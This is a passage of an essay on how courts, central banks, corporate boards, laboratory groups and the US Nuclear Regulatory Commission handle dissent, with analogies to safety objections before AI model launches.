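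The division of an appeals court offered a better test of whether court size affects dissent. At the start of the 1980s Congress split the Fifth Circuit, whose territory ran from Texas to Florida, into two smaller courts. Its judges had dissented in 3.6% of cases before the split, and the judges of the two new courts dissented in 1.7%. Court size made no measurable difference once Epstein and colleagues allowed for a sharp rise in the number of cases per judge. The courts had also shrunk less than it appeared, because ten of the old court's 25 judges had joined only in 1980. For most of the earlier period about 15 judges had done the work, compared with 13 and 12 on the new courts.

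The evidence for workload is therefore firmer than the evidence for collegiality, which Epstein and colleagues never observed directly. The Supreme Court also fits the collegiality theory poorly. Its nine justices hear every case together, so they should be the most reluctant to annoy one another, yet the dissent rate is roughly seven times higher than in the appeals courts. By the model's arithmetic, the larger panel should only about double disagreement. Epstein and colleagues attribute the rest partly to time, because a justice writes eight to ten majority opinions a year and an appeals judge about 54.

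Disagreement itself may also be greater at the top of the judiciary. *Rational choice attitudinalism* (Cameron and Kornhauser, 2015), a review of the three researchers' later book, reports the book's finding that ideology matters more at each step up the judicial hierarchy. Such studies usually measure ideology crudely, by the party of the president who appointed the judge.

An organisation that wants written objections therefore has to give people time to write them. A judge with too many cases writes the required majority opinions and skips the optional dissents. A safety researcher just before a launch faces much the same choice between required work and writing an objection.

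### The US Supreme Court after 1941

The Supreme Court did not always divide so openly. In *On the Mysterious Demise of Consensual Norms*, Walker, Epstein and Dixon (1988) examined the early 1940s, when the rate of separate opinions rose sharply and apparently never fell back. They considered several explanations, including the court's growing freedom to choose its own cases and the arrival of new justices, but gave the most weight to Harlan Fiske Stone, who became chief justice in 1941. Stone had often dissented himself and did not press his colleagues for unanimity. The rules on dissent did not change when he took over.

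This account is right only if earlier justices disagreed in private and hid it, and they might simply have agreed. Epstein, Segal and Spaeth (2001), in *The Norm of Consensus on the U.S. Supreme Court*, pointed out that scholars had repeated the account for forty years without systematic evidence of hidden disagreement. They then checked the private records of Morrison Waite, chief justice from 1874 to 1888, who had noted his colleagues' votes in conference. The justices had disagreed far more often in conference than in their published opinions.

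Other researchers doubt that one chief justice explains so much. According to *Of time and consensual norms in the Supreme Court*, the justices themselves create and sustain such norms, and the chief's behaviour is one influence among several. In *The Evolution of Consensus in the U.S. Supreme Court*, Rice and Zorn (2014) analysed the emotional tone of opinions rather than counting separate opinions, which they thought was too crude a measure for the nineteenth century, when justices could disagree without writing separately.

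The traditional reason for chief justices to discourage dissent is to protect public respect for the court. Zink, Spriggs and Scott (2009) tested this reasoning in an experiment that gave people accounts of Supreme Court decisions, varying the size of the majority and whether the court had followed its own precedents. People were more willing to agree with and accept a decision when the majority was large, even if the outcome went against their politics. This gives some support to John Marshall's preference for a single opinion. But the participants read only short descriptions of rulings, which did not mention justices who had disagreed and kept quiet, so the experiment cannot show how much respect a court would lose if the public learned that some justices had hidden their disagreement.

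### The transcripts that nobody destroyed

The best evidence on secrecy comes from a clerical accident at the Federal Reserve, the US central bank. Its Federal Open Market Committee (FOMC) meets about eight times a year to set interest rates. The committee has 19 officials: seven governors based in Washington and 12 presidents of regional Federal Reserve banks. All 19 join the discussion, but only 12 vote at any one meeting.

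Fed staff had taped the meetings since the 1970s to help write the minutes, and members believed that no other record survived once the minutes were out. Staff did record over the tapes, but they kept typed transcripts. Most members learned this in October 1993, when Congress was pressing the Fed to be more open. Alan Greenspan, the chair, had told Congress that if members expected publication, the record would become "a sterile set of bland pronouncements". The Fed nevertheless agreed within weeks to release the old transcripts after a five-year delay, and later extended the policy to new ones. Researchers could now compare what officials said when they thought no outsider would ever read their words with what the same officials said once they knew the transcripts would be published.

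At Greenspan's meetings, members first described the state of the economy, Greenspan proposed an interest rate, the others responded, and then the voting members voted. Meade and Stasavage, in *Publicity of Debate and the Incentive to Dissent* (2008), coded the responses at 72 meetings between 1989 and 1997. After 1993 officials were less likely to tell Greenspan that they disagreed, even after allowing for economic conditions and the Fed's inflation forecasts. In an earlier version, Meade and Stasavage (2004) found the same for disagreement about the "bias", the committee's stated leaning on future rates.

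Votes are a useful check because the Fed had always published them. The release of transcripts should therefore not have changed how officials voted, and it did not. Officials also became less likely to argue against a proposal and then vote for it, as one would expect if arguments and votes were now equally public.

Meade and Stasavage attribute the change to career concerns, meaning people's wish to look competent to future employers or to their profession. An official who is unsure of his own judgement is safer agreeing with the chair than risking being the only one on record with a mistake. Lawrence Roos, a former president of the St. Louis Fed, had years earlier described such an official as "a young, career-oriented President who's got a family to feed".

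A simple before-and-after comparison is weak evidence, however, because much else changed in the 1990s. The economy recovered from a recession, and President Clinton appointed governors with more academic backgrounds.

### More preparation and more conformity

Hansen, McMahon and Prat (2018), in *Transparency and Deliberation Within the FOMC*, dealt with this problem by comparing newcomers and veterans at the same meetings. Both face the same economy, but newcomers still have a reputation to make, so publication should affect them more. The researchers also separated the two main parts of each meeting. Members prepare their remarks on the economy for weeks, but in the policy discussion they respond to Greenspan's proposal and to one another. The researchers tracked what each person talked about by using an algorithm to sort the words in the transcripts into 40 topics.

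In the policy discussion, the average member spoke about 30% more words after 1993 but made 16% fewer separate statements and asked 29% fewer questions. Members were reading out longer speeches and arguing less. Part of this change could come from the transcripts themselves, because Fed staff began lightly editing them after 1993 and may have removed interruptions. But editing should affect everyone's remarks alike, and newcomers changed more than veterans. Relative to colleagues with 20 more years at the Fed, newcomers cut their questions in the policy discussion by about half the pre-1993 average. They also covered a narrower range of topics and used less of the language associated with dissent.

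In the economic discussion, however, the same newcomers cited many more figures and raised a wider range of subjects than veterans did, which suggests they had prepared more. They also gained influence after 1993, as the topics they raised became better predictors of what the rest of the committee, including Greenspan, discussed afterwards. Hansen and colleagues concluded that the gain from preparation was probably at least as large as the loss from conformity.

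That conclusion depends on treating influence over topics as a sign of useful information. A newcomer could draw Greenspan into discussing house prices without changing the interest rate, and Hansen and colleagues don't claim that American monetary policy improved. Their evidence on dissent is also fragile. When they compared newcomers and veterans using Meade and Stasavage's hand-coded measure, the effect was in the same direction but not statistically significant. The effect on their own measure was no longer significant when the algorithm used 70 topics instead of 40. The fall in newcomers' questions doesn't depend on the algorithm.

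Some of the missing argument may have moved to unrecorded conversations. Laurence Meyer, who became a governor in 1996, recalled that Greenspan visited each governor in the week before a meeting to explain which way he was leaning. The regional presidents, scattered across the country, had fewer chances to talk privately. Hansen and colleagues repeated their analysis without the governors and found stronger effects, so private conversations in Washington can't be the whole explanation.

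### Whether the lost dissent was worth having

Fewer objections are a loss only if the objections were useful. In *Career Concerns in Collective Decision-Making*, Iaryczower, Lopez Moctezuma and Moscariello (2026) tried to estimate how useful they were, using 5,570 individual recommendations from 347 meetings between 1970 and 2008. They too found less disagreement with the chair after 1993. It fell by about ten percentage points among governors, from 29%, and by about four among regional presidents. Governors work in the same building as the chair, so the difference could also be explained by governors raising more of their disagreements in private, although the researchers attribute it to reputation.

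They then built a model of the committee. Each member receives an imperfect private signal of whether the economy is in a boom, which calls for higher rates, or a recession, which calls for lower ones. Members differ in how well they read the economy and in whether they would rather err by setting rates too high or too low. They also want outsiders to think they are experts. A member's recommendation affects his reputation much more when the public can see it than when the public sees only the committee's decision. By comparing behaviour with and without publication, the researchers could estimate how much members cared about reputation, and then calculate how often members would have recommended the right policy in each case.

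Publication was beneficial overall, producing better recommendations in recessions but worse ones in booms. The main reason was that officials who habitually leaned towards high or low rates suppressed that lean to look competent and unbiased. On this account, some of the dissent that disappeared after 1993 had been prejudice, and the committee was better off without it. Meade and Stasavage had drawn nearly the opposite lesson, suggesting that fear of going on the record may have let Greenspan's views dominate at a time when, some critics said, rates were too low.

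The newer result depends on stronger assumptions. The model treats every recommendation as either higher or lower and estimates the right answer from the members' own behaviour. After 1993, regional presidents also gave more weight to unemployment in their own districts, which in the model leads to more errors when regional conditions differ. Publishing the discussions apparently led some officials to hide their prejudices and others to appeal to a local audience.

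Howes, Dordal i Carreras and colleagues (2025), in *How Monetary Policy Is Made*, built a dataset from transcripts of 268 FOMC meetings held between 1966 and 1990, when members believed they were speaking in private. Greenspan warned in 1993 that anyone who spent six or eight months reading the raw transcripts wouldn't like it. Most are 80 to 100 pages long.

### Publishing the vote or publishing the discussion

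The 1993 episode tests only the effect of publishing discussions, because the Fed was already publishing votes. Those published votes seem to have understated disagreement all along. Between 1970 and 2008, 22% of the recommendations that members voiced in the FOMC differed from the final decision, but only 7% of formal votes did. There was a similar gap among Waite's colleagues in the nineteenth century. Some of the gap is innocent, since people change their minds, and a difference of a quarter of a percentage point may not seem worth a public split.

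The Bank of England's Monetary Policy Committee, which sets British interest rates, also publishes each member's vote by name, and its members have been about twice as likely as the Fed's to dissent. Each of the nine members answers individually to Parliament for their votes, and the governor is not expected to win every time. In August 2005 the committee voted five to four to cut rates, outvoting the governor, Mervyn King. At the Fed, every policy the FOMC adopted between 1970 and 2008 followed the chair's proposal. Both banks publish votes by name, so publication can't explain the difference. Members' expectations of one another and of the chair seem to matter more, as they did when Stone became chief justice of the Supreme Court.

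Named votes can also show a compromise. In August 2025 four members of the Bank of England's Monetary Policy Committee wanted to cut rates by a quarter of a percentage point, four wanted no change, and Alan Taylor wanted a cut of half a point. No option had a majority, so the committee voted again, for the first time in its history, and Taylor backed the smaller cut. The Bank announced both rounds, so the public can see that he preferred a larger cut and accepted the smaller one to let the committee decide. This is a fair example of "disagree and commit" in which the disagreement stays on the record.

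The committee has treated its discussions differently. By custom its members spent one day of each meeting in open debate and another reading out prepared statements of how they would vote and why. In 2015 the Bank committed to publishing transcripts of the second day after eight years, but not of the first. Hansen and colleagues endorse this division. Members have finished thinking by the second day, so publication can make them prepare better without making them cautious. A transcript of the first day could discourage them from trying out ideas they might drop an hour later.

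The evidence supports that distinction, with some reservations. In the Fed's transcripts, conformity appeared mainly in the unscripted part of the meeting and extra preparation mainly in the scripted part. Courts make a similar distinction by publishing opinions and keeping the conference private. But the argument for the British arrangement is inferred from the Fed's experience, not from a comparison of the Bank of England's own meetings before and after 2015. The 2026 estimates also suggest that a committee can make better decisions even if it loses some candour. The Fed publishes its transcripts after five years, whereas a safety team that expected its working notes to be published within a month would have far more reason to be careful. No evidence from central banks directly addresses that case.

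### Chinese directors who vote against the board

A judge with life tenure risks little by dissenting and a central banker risks embarrassment, but a company director depends on the people she votes against. Directors' votes are normally secret, but since the end of 2004 Chinese regulators have required listed companies to disclose when an independent director declines to support a proposal. Independent directors, who have no other job or major interest in the company, normally make up a third of the board, though in practice the controlling shareholder or the chair often picks them.

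Jiang, Wan and Zhao (2016) used these disclosures from 2004 to 2012. Boards that see dissent differ from boards that don't, so the researchers compared directors on the same board voting on the same kinds of proposal. Directors with more of their career ahead of them and a more valuable reputation were more likely to object. Over time, dissenters gained more seats on other boards and were less likely to be punished by regulators. Shareholders, lenders and regulators also reacted to news of dissent, and the researchers think these reactions produced most of the improvement in how companies behaved.

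The ambitious directors in China spoke up, while the ambitious newcomers at the Fed went quiet. The two findings are compatible if people tailor what they say to whoever will judge them. A Fed newcomer's reputation depends on experts who may mistake a lone opinion for an error. An independent director's depends partly on regulators and investors, who value willingness to challenge management. Models of career concerns allow for both cases, predicting that people unsure of their ability will follow others and that people confident of it may exaggerate their differences.

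Ma and Khanna (2016) studied the same disclosures and reached a much less encouraging conclusion about the rewards for dissent. They found that independent directors were more likely to dissent once the chair who had appointed them had left the board. Dissents also clustered in the 60 days before a chair or an independent director departed. Many directors therefore objected when they no longer owed anyone loyalty or had little left to lose. British ministers also tend to speak more openly at that point. Dissenters lost income and were more likely to drop out of the market for directorships altogether. The company's share price fell by about 1% around the announcement of a dissent.

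The two studies reach different conclusions about whether dissent helps or hurts directors' careers, and neither could assign dissents at random. Dissenters in Ma and Khanna's data were often leaving anyway, so some of what looks like punishment may be a career already winding down. Directors of troubled companies also have more to object to, and serving at such a company looks worse on their record. The rewards that Jiang, Wan and Zhao found came eventually, and only directors who stayed in the market could receive them. Neither study's data can identify directors who saw a problem and resigned, citing other commitments.

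Resigning became more common after November 2021, when a court in Guangzhou held five independent directors of Kangmei Pharmaceutical liable for investors' losses from the company's false accounts. The five had signed the reports, and each was liable for up to 5% or 10% of the losses, which were about 2.5 billion yuan. Dozens of independent directors at other companies resigned in the following weeks. Under Chinese company law, directors can also escape liability for an unlawful resolution if the minutes record their objection to it.

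## Experiments and field studies on disagreement in teams

Voting records show that judges and central bankers hide disagreement, but researchers cannot rerun their decisions under different rules to find out why. Economists have modelled the reasons, and psychologists have staged disagreements in laboratories and surveyed teams at work.

### Why experts close ranks

Visser and Swank (2007), in *On Committees of Experts*, assumed that committee members want to make the right decision and also want outsiders to think they are competent. In the simplest version, two experts must decide whether to approve a project that looks, before anyone studies it, slightly worse than doing nothing. Each forms a private view of the project. A competent expert always judges it correctly, while an incompetent one does no better than chance. Neither expert knows whether he is competent, and outsiders never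 learn whether the project was good.

In Visser and Swank's model, two competent experts always agree, so outsiders who hear of a disagreement know that at least one of the two is incompetent. If outsiders initially give each expert a two-thirds chance of being competent, that chance rises to about 77% when they learn that the experts agreed and falls to 40% when they learn of a disagreement. It falls for both experts because outsiders cannot tell who was right. Once the decision is made, both the winner and the loser therefore gain by claiming that they agreed all along. Visser and Swank quote a former Federal Reserve governor, Schultz, who recommended the same conduct: "We should argue in the Board meetings but close ranks in public."

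Concern for reputation can also distort the decision. The experts should approve the project only if both like it, so outsiders take approval as a sign of agreement and suspect that a rejection followed a split. Experts who care enough about their reputations will sometimes approve a project they disagree about. The reputational advantage belongs to whichever option seemed unlikely beforehand, so this doesn't mean that AI companies will launch recklessly. At a company where everyone expects a launch, a cancellation is better evidence of agreement, but the experts present a united front in either case.

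The voting rule matters too, because some members care more about appearances than others. Imagine a committee of five in which two members care little and three care a lot. If approval must be unanimous, the three always exaggerate the project's merits, so their colleagues ignore them and the decision depends on what the other two know. If three votes are enough, the two understate the project's merits, and the decision depends on honest reports from the other three, who are too keen to approve. By this reasoning, giving a safety team a veto could shift the decision to people less biased toward approval, but also make colleagues less frank with the team.

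Swank, Swank and Visser (2007), in *How committees of experts interact with the outside world*, predicted that if outsiders insisted on watching a committee's debate, members would settle the matter in a private meeting beforehand and show full agreement at the public one.

*Strategic Expert Committees and the Markets That Assess Them* (Renes and Visser, 2024) turned the model into a game with 282 participants, mostly economics and business students. Each member of a pair saw a coloured ball that hinted at the right answer. The pair then discussed the decision in a private chat and chose either a safe option or a risky one. In some sessions, each member then told evaluators how confident they were in the decision, and the evaluators estimated how likely that member was to have had good information. Only some members earned more when the evaluators rated them highly.

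Members whose pay depended on the ratings called themselves "very confident" 71% of the time, compared with 28% for the others. Statements of doubt fell from about 8% to 3%. Evaluators knew that these members gained from high ratings but still rated the "very confident" ones about 22 points higher on a 100-point scale than those who expressed doubt. In the private chat, by contrast, members misreported the colour of their ball less than 1% of the time.

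The other prediction failed, because pairs with conflicting evidence took the risky option about as often whether or not anyone was rating them. In an earlier, 2018 version of the paper, Renes and Visser also found little evidence that pairs formed their united fronts deliberately. Each member had a reason to sound sure, so a company could present a united front without a rule requiring one.

### One ally

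In experiments in the 1950s, the psychologist Solomon Asch studied the pressure to agree with a group. A student joined several people he believed were fellow volunteers and had to say which of three lines matched a fourth in length. The others were Asch's accomplices, and in 12 of the 18 rounds they all named the same wrong line before the student's turn. People judging the lines alone made mistakes less than 1% of the time. Asch's 123 subjects gave the wrong answer in about 37% of the rounds in which the others did, although roughly a quarter of them never went along.

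Asch then gave some subjects an ally, as he described in *Opinions and Social Pressure* (1955). When one accomplice answered truthfully, subjects made only about a quarter as many errors. Errors also fell, to 9%, when one accomplice broke with the group by choosing a line that was further off than the majority's. Charlan Nemeth, a psychologist who studies dissent, says in Behavioral Scientist's *Stop Playing Devil's Advocate, and Other Advice for Better Decision Making* that a majority's power lies in its unanimity, so one challenger frees the others even if that challenger is wrong.

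In two further versions, subjects lost their ally partway through. When the ally started agreeing with the majority after six rounds, the subjects' errors rose abruptly. When he left the room instead, errors rose less. A safety researcher who argues against a launch and then praises it in a company post is like the ally who changed sides, while one who resigns is like the ally who left. The comparison is loose, since Asch's subjects were judging lines and did not know why the ally had switched. But it suggests that requiring public support can discourage colleagues who still have doubts, as well as misinform the public.

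Later researchers have found similar levels of conformity. *The power of social influence* (Franzen and Mader, 2023) repeated the line-judging experiment with 210 subjects, each facing five accomplices, and found an error rate of 33%. A 2019 study in Bosnia and Herzegovina, which FORRT's *Studies of independence and conformity* lists among the successful replications, found a rate of 35.4%. When Franzen and Mader paid subjects for correct answers, the error rate fell to 25%. When they replaced the lines with political statements, subjects went along with the group 38% of the time. Of the traits they tested, including intelligence and self-esteem, only openness to experience showed a convincing link to conformity, so a company would probably struggle to solve the problem through hiring.

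Whether higher stakes make people speak up seems to depend on how clear the answer is. Baron, Vandello and Brunsman (1996) asked students to pick a suspect out of a line-up while accomplices gave wrong answers. Raising the stakes cut conformity from 33% to 16% when the task was easy, but increased it from 35% to 51% when the task was hard, because people who were unsure and wanted to be right relied more on the others. Judging whether a model is safe to release is usually hard, so high stakes may also increase conformity in those decisions.

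### What a dissenter adds to the discussion

Silence harms a group most when its members know different things. In what psychologists call a hidden profile, the facts everyone shares favor one option, but the facts individuals hold separately favor a better one. In the first such experiment, by Stasser and Titus in 1985, 83% of groups chose the best option when every member had all the facts, but only 18% did when the facts were scattered. Contrary to Stasser and Titus's prediction, groups that started out divided did no better.

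Schulz-Hardt, Brodbeck and colleagues (2006), in *Group Decision Making in Hidden Profile Situations*, tested the idea again with better control over who disagreed with whom. Groups of three students chose a pilot for an airline from four candidates. Candidate C had seven good points and three bad ones, and each of the others had four good and six bad. The researchers divided the information so that each student saw C as evenly balanced and the other three as clearly good. Students studied their information sheets, wrote down a favourite and handed the sheets in. The researchers then formed groups according to those preferences and told them that the members held different facts and that one candidate was clearly best.

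| Group at the start | Groups that chose the best candidate |
|---|---|
| All three preferred the same wrong candidate | 2 of 28 (7%) |
| Members disagreed and nobody was right | 12 of 46 (26%) |
| Members disagreed and one was right | 26 of 42 (62%) |
| Everyone had all the facts | 19 of 19 (100%) |

Disagreement helped even when every member started out wrong, because it kept people talking. Divided groups spent about 26 minutes on the decision and mentioned 71% of the facts, while groups that agreed at the outset spent 15 minutes and mentioned 54%. In one group that agreed, the members named their favourite and chose him without discussing any facts. A second dissenting view didn't improve the results. The best candidate was chosen by 44% of groups with a single dissenter and 43% of groups in which all three members disagreed.

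The evidence that disagreement helps even when no member is right is weaker, because that effect only just reached statistical significance. Groups gained more when someone already favoured the best candidate. The researchers could not assign that opinion at random, so they formed those groups around the few students who had reached it despite being given misleading information. Those students may also have been better at arguing for it.

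A company might try to get these benefits by appointing someone to object. *How to Make the Best Decisions* (Spirituality & Health, 2018) describes how Nemeth and colleagues tested this in 2001 with a dispute over compensation in a legal case. Each participant favoured a low award and learned that two others agreed. In some groups, another member argued for a high award. Participants believed either that this was the member's real opinion or that the experimenter had asked for a devil's advocate, but the arguments were word for word the same. When participants then listed their thoughts about the case, those who had faced a devil's advocate mostly came up with more reasons for their original view, while those who had faced a sincere opponent thought more widely.

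In a follow-up, also from 2001, Nemeth, Brown and Rogers counted the solutions that participants produced and judged their quality. They compared a sincere dissenter with three kinds of devil's advocate: one whose real opinion nobody knew, one known to disagree with the assigned position, and one known to hold it. The sincere dissenter prompted more and better solutions than any of the three. Even an advocate who agreed with the assigned position was less stimulating once the others knew it had been assigned. Nemeth thinks people cannot really argue with someone who is pretending, because the pretender cannot be persuaded.

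Appointed critics may still be better than none. Schulz-Hardt and colleagues cite two reviews which found that devil's advocates and similar techniques improve group decisions, though they note that the gain might come from the structure these techniques give a meeting. Unlike Nemeth's advocates, a red team, which a company assigns to attack its own model, can bring new evidence as well as arguments. Nemeth's results matter more for a launch meeting where everyone has seen the same evaluations and one person has the job of raising doubts. Colleagues can dismiss those doubts as part of the job, even when the person means them.

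In three studies, Tost, Gino and Larrick (2013) found that leaders who felt powerful talked more, which reduced communication in their teams and worsened their teams' performance. This happened only when the leader held a formal position, because the effect depended on the other members deferring to the leader. De Dreu and West (2001), in *Minority dissent and team innovation*, found that teams with more dissent innovated more only if their members participated heavily in decisions.

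### Whether dissent weakens commitment

The main argument for collective ownership is that people work harder for decisions they regard as their own. In *Discussing the Effects of Conflict on Strategic Decision Making Performance*, Amason and Schweiger (1997) describe the fear behind this argument, that conflict can undermine the commitment a team needs to carry out its decision. Management scholars have long assumed that agreement among top managers improves results by producing commitment, but Bragaw and Misangyi (2020) note that studies of consensus and company performance have found positive, negative and null effects.

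Korsgaard, Schweiger and Sapienza (1995), in *Building Commitment, Attachment, and Trust in Strategic Decision-Making Teams*, tested how existing management teams were affected by whether the leader considered members' input and how much influence members had on the decision. Both made members more likely to see the procedure as fair. Members who thought it fair were more committed to the decision, more attached to the group and more trusting of the leader. Perceived fairness accounted for only part of the effect on commitment.

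The finding matters because leaders can consider everyone's input even though they can't decide in everyone's favor. The researchers used "commitment" to mean how far members accepted the decision and intended to cooperate in carrying it out, which is close to the strict reading of "disagree and commit". This meaning doesn't include telling outsiders that the decision was right, so a member who carried out a launch in full and left a written objection on file would count as committed.

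Dooley and Fryxell (1999), in *Attaining Decision Quality and Commitment From Dissent*, studied real decisions by the leadership teams of American hospitals. They found that whether dissent leads to good decisions that people also support depends on trust. The two sides of trust they examined, loyalty and competence, played different roles. A team that thinks a critic is loyal can treat her criticism as help rather than as an attack, and a team that thinks she is competent has reason to take it seriously. Safety researchers may not seem loyal if product staff suspect them of opposing the company's whole business, and may not seem competent if their evidence consists of hunches.

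The hospital study relied on people's ratings of their own past decisions. Schulz-Hardt and colleagues object to this method because people who believe healthy debate produces good decisions may remember more debate before the decisions that turned out well. The study also cannot establish whether the trust or the constructive dissent came first.

Amy Edmondson of Harvard Business School uses the term psychological safety for a team's shared belief that its members can take interpersonal risks, such as admitting a mistake or questioning a plan. In a 1999 study of 51 teams at a manufacturing company, she found that teams with more psychological safety did more to learn from errors, and that teams that learned more performed better. In an earlier study of hospital wards, she had found that better-led wards recorded more medication errors, and she came to suspect that their nurses were more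 willing to report them. Similarly, if a company starts recording safety objections and the number rises, it may mean only that people have begun to trust the system.

Frazier and colleagues (2017) combined 136 samples, covering more than 22,000 people, in a meta-analysis. Psychological safety was associated with more information sharing, better performance and stronger commitment. Most of the underlying studies are surveys, so these associations may partly reflect contented employees rating everything highly. Still, if freedom to disagree regularly damaged commitment, psychological safety and commitment should not rise together.

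The evidence on open conflict is more mixed. In a meta-analysis of 116 studies and 8,880 groups, de Wit, Greer and Jehn (2012) found that, on average, disagreement about the work had little relation to how well groups performed. The relation was more favourable in top management teams, and in studies where disagreement about the work was less closely linked to personal friction. Schulz-Hardt's students had just met and had no old grievances to bring into the discussion, unlike a safety team and a product team that have fought over the last four launches.

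### From the laboratory to a launch meeting

Most of the experimental subjects were students who spent an hour or two on a task. Schulz-Hardt's participants earned nine euros and a chance of winning a music voucher. In PsyPost's *Skeptical scientists revisit Solomon Asch's classic conformity experiments* (2023), Franzen and Mader acknowledged that their payments were small and suggested studying other incentives, such as social reputation. Nobody in these experiments could lose a job, a visa or a friend by disagreeing, and nobody held share options whose value depended on a product launching on time, so the experiments probably understate the pressure to keep quiet at an AI company.

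These experiments may also overstate how much good a dissenter does. The airline groups had to reach a unanimous decision, so the other two members could not outvote the dissenter. They also knew that a right answer existed and that their members had the facts needed to find it. At a launch meeting, the executive can listen to the dissenter and approve the release anyway, and the decisive fact may be one that nobody in the company has discovered.

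The commitment studies come closer to working life because they used real management teams, but Korsgaard and colleagues tested whether being heard increases commitment, not whether silence does. A fair test would give two groups of overruled employees the same hearing, but require one group to support the decision in public and let the other leave a signed objection that colleagues might read. It would then measure how well each group carried out the work. None of the studies described here made that comparison, so the claim that commitment needs silence is untested rather than refuted.

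Asch's results could support an argument for keeping dissent quiet. If having one ally makes people more willing to say what they see, a signed objection might make colleagues more willing to doubt a decision while they are carrying it out. That is a real drawback when a team has to finish difficult work quickly, but a company should want those doubts if the objection turns out to be right. Sending the record to a board member or an auditor instead of the whole team reduces the drawback, but then colleagues with the same doubt won't learn that they have an ally.

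If having their input considered is enough to make people more committed to a decision, an executive can win their cooperation by listening attentively to a warning and changing nothing. Korsgaard's team measured how members felt about the decision, and people can feel fairly treated by a process that ignored a sound objection, as Hirschman's Vietnam officials may have done. Making the objection visible guards against this because somebody has to answer it.

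## Dissent procedures in nuclear, space and diplomatic agencies

The Nuclear Regulatory Commission, which licenses and inspects American nuclear plants, requires managers to answer technical objections from staff. NASA wrote a dissent rule after losing two space shuttles and their crews. The State Department has let diplomats send dissenting messages to its leaders since 1971. All three agencies expect staff who object to a decision to keep carrying it out.

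### Objecting to a nuclear regulator

An engineer at the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) who thinks a draft document is wrong can refuse to sign it and demand an answer before it goes out. The agency calls this non-concurrence, and NRC (2020) sets out the steps. Anyone who wrote, contributed to, reviewed or has to sign the draft can use the process, and managers can let others use it. The engineer normally has to talk to her supervisor first, then fills in a form giving her reasons, the effect on the agency's mission and her proposed alternative. Her supervisor adds comments, and a senior executive above the person signing the document takes charge of the reply. A coordinator agrees a summary of the issues with her and writes an evaluation.

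Everyone else who has to sign the draft then receives the form, and anyone who has already signed can withdraw their signature. Colleagues with the same doubt learn that someone else shares it while they can still act. The document normally cannot go out until the evaluation is finished. Managers may not hold the engineer responsible for the delay, but she must still do any work that follows from the final decision.

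An employee can dissent without leaving much of a trace. If she asks managers to take her name off the list of signatories, her supervisor has to tell the others why, but nobody has to answer her in writing. If she files an objection and is later satisfied, the form stays in the archive but the published document does not mention the objection.

An employee of the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) can file a Differing Professional Opinion once the agency has settled its position. Contractors can also file one but cannot appeal (NRC, 2023). The objector describes the existing position, her disagreement and the likely consequences of ignoring it, and can suggest experts to review the case. A panel, normally of three people including one she suggested, investigates and reports to the head of the office that took the disputed position. That official can reject the panel's advice but must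 give the objector written reasons. She then has 15 business days to appeal to the agency's executive director or, for some offices, to its commissioners.

The disputed position stays in force during the review, although staff must alert senior officials if the objection suggests an immediate danger. The NRC does not accept anonymous opinions, but a manager can file one for an employee who does not want to be named. The agency keeps each case file for 30 years and lists closed cases on an internal website. Managers decide whether to publish a file, and anyone can request it under freedom of information law.

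An objector can lose the ruling and still change how the agency works. In one case, an objector challenged the NRC's decision to let the Palo Verde plant in Arizona run for up to 62 days without one of its emergency diesel generators. In *NRC's Decision Making*, the Union of Concerned Scientists, an advocacy group that often criticises the agency, complains that managers chose most of the panel reviewing the objection and that the majority duly sided with them. But the panel made 18 observations about how the agency had reached its decision. In one, it recommended clearer guidance on requests that a plant's owner splits into two, if such requests became more common.

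### An inspector and an earthquake fault

Michael Peck was the NRC's senior resident inspector at Diablo Canyon, a nuclear plant on the Californian coast. In 2008 the plant's owner reported a previously unknown earthquake fault close to the reactors. Peck came to believe that this fault and others nearby could shake the plant harder than its licence allowed for. In January 2012 he refused to concur with an inspection report on the subject, and in July 2013 he filed a Differing Professional Opinion. He wanted the reactors shut down until the owner showed that they met the licence.

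The panel disagreed with Peck, concluding that engineers had already analysed the plant for a stronger earthquake on a larger fault, and the responsible director ruled against him in May 2014. Peck appealed. In August, while the appeal was pending, the Associated Press obtained his objection and published the story. The reactors ran throughout the process, which took about fourteen months and ended in September when the executive director rejected the appeal. The agency released the case file.

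Peck's dissent went through the full procedure, including review by an independent panel and a final ruling from the agency's top staff official. Anyone can now compare his argument with the agency's reply. But the public first learned of his argument from a leak, after the agency had been considering it for a year.

An earlier case moved at a similar pace. In October 2008 an employee objected to how the NRC was closing a long-running question about whether debris could clog reactors' emergency cooling systems. Leeds appointed three reviewers four weeks later (*Ad Hoc Review Panel*, 2008). The appeal reached the executive director in July 2009, according to a list of documents (NRC, 2010). The agency released the papers in 2010 after a freedom of information request, which is in its records of the case.

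### Fear of using the procedure

In a review of the programme, NRC (2002) advised the agency to add an appeal stage and reduce fear of retaliation. Sixteen years later, the agency was still concerned enough to complete a study of "reprisal and chilling effect". A further NRC review collected staff complaints about both procedures and based its recommendations on them. The agency then rewrote the rules for both. Managers who punish an objector can face discipline. The inspector general, the agency's internal watchdog, can supply the number of reprisal complaints and the number upheld by investigations.

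Hastings-Woodhouse (2025), in *Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project*, reports that fear of retaliation has often deterred federal employees from using dissent channels, and that retaliation has occasionally happened despite formal bans. The Office of Special Counsel, which investigates reprisals against federal whistleblowers, has called it "untested" whether whistleblower protection law covers these channels. An NRC employee can complain to that office, but it is uncertain whether a court would side with her.

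According to Nuclear News' *NRC rolls out changes to Differing Views Program* (2026), NRC staff use the two procedures about ten times a year or fewer, while the agency makes thousands of decisions. Most disagreements are probably resolved in conversation, as the rules intend. But fear would also produce a low number, and the count alone can't distinguish between the two explanations.

### Faster answers in 2026

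In March 2026 the NRC set a goal of finishing non-concurrences in 11 to 15 business days, when they had historically taken 59. It also cut its goal for a Differing Professional Opinion from 135 business days to between 11 and 21. In the 2024 ADVANCE Act, Congress had told the agency to keep the delay from an objection proportionate to its importance for safety, and in 2025 the president ordered faster licensing. The Nuclear Innovation Alliance's *Report on Improving NRC Organizational Culture* (2025) had also recommended quicker handling and ways to settle disputes without escalating them.

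Mike King, the executive director, told Nuclear News that the old process was slow and that many of the issues were "not all that safety significant". Staff who handle an objection now work on it full-time until they finish, instead of fitting it around their normal work. The agency also checks whether it has already answered the same objection, and ranks each new one by safety importance to decide how much effort to give it.

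The case for speed is good, since an answer that takes a year may come too late to matter. But under the old timetable the panel alone had 75 business days to investigate. A full-time reviewer may do in three weeks what a part-time panel did in fifteen, though the agency's evidence so far comes from two trials, which took 7.5 business days on average. Both were non-concurrences, which don't need an independent panel. The ranking is a larger risk. Peck argued that his colleagues had underestimated a danger, and an objection of that kind may look minor to someone who shares their estimate.

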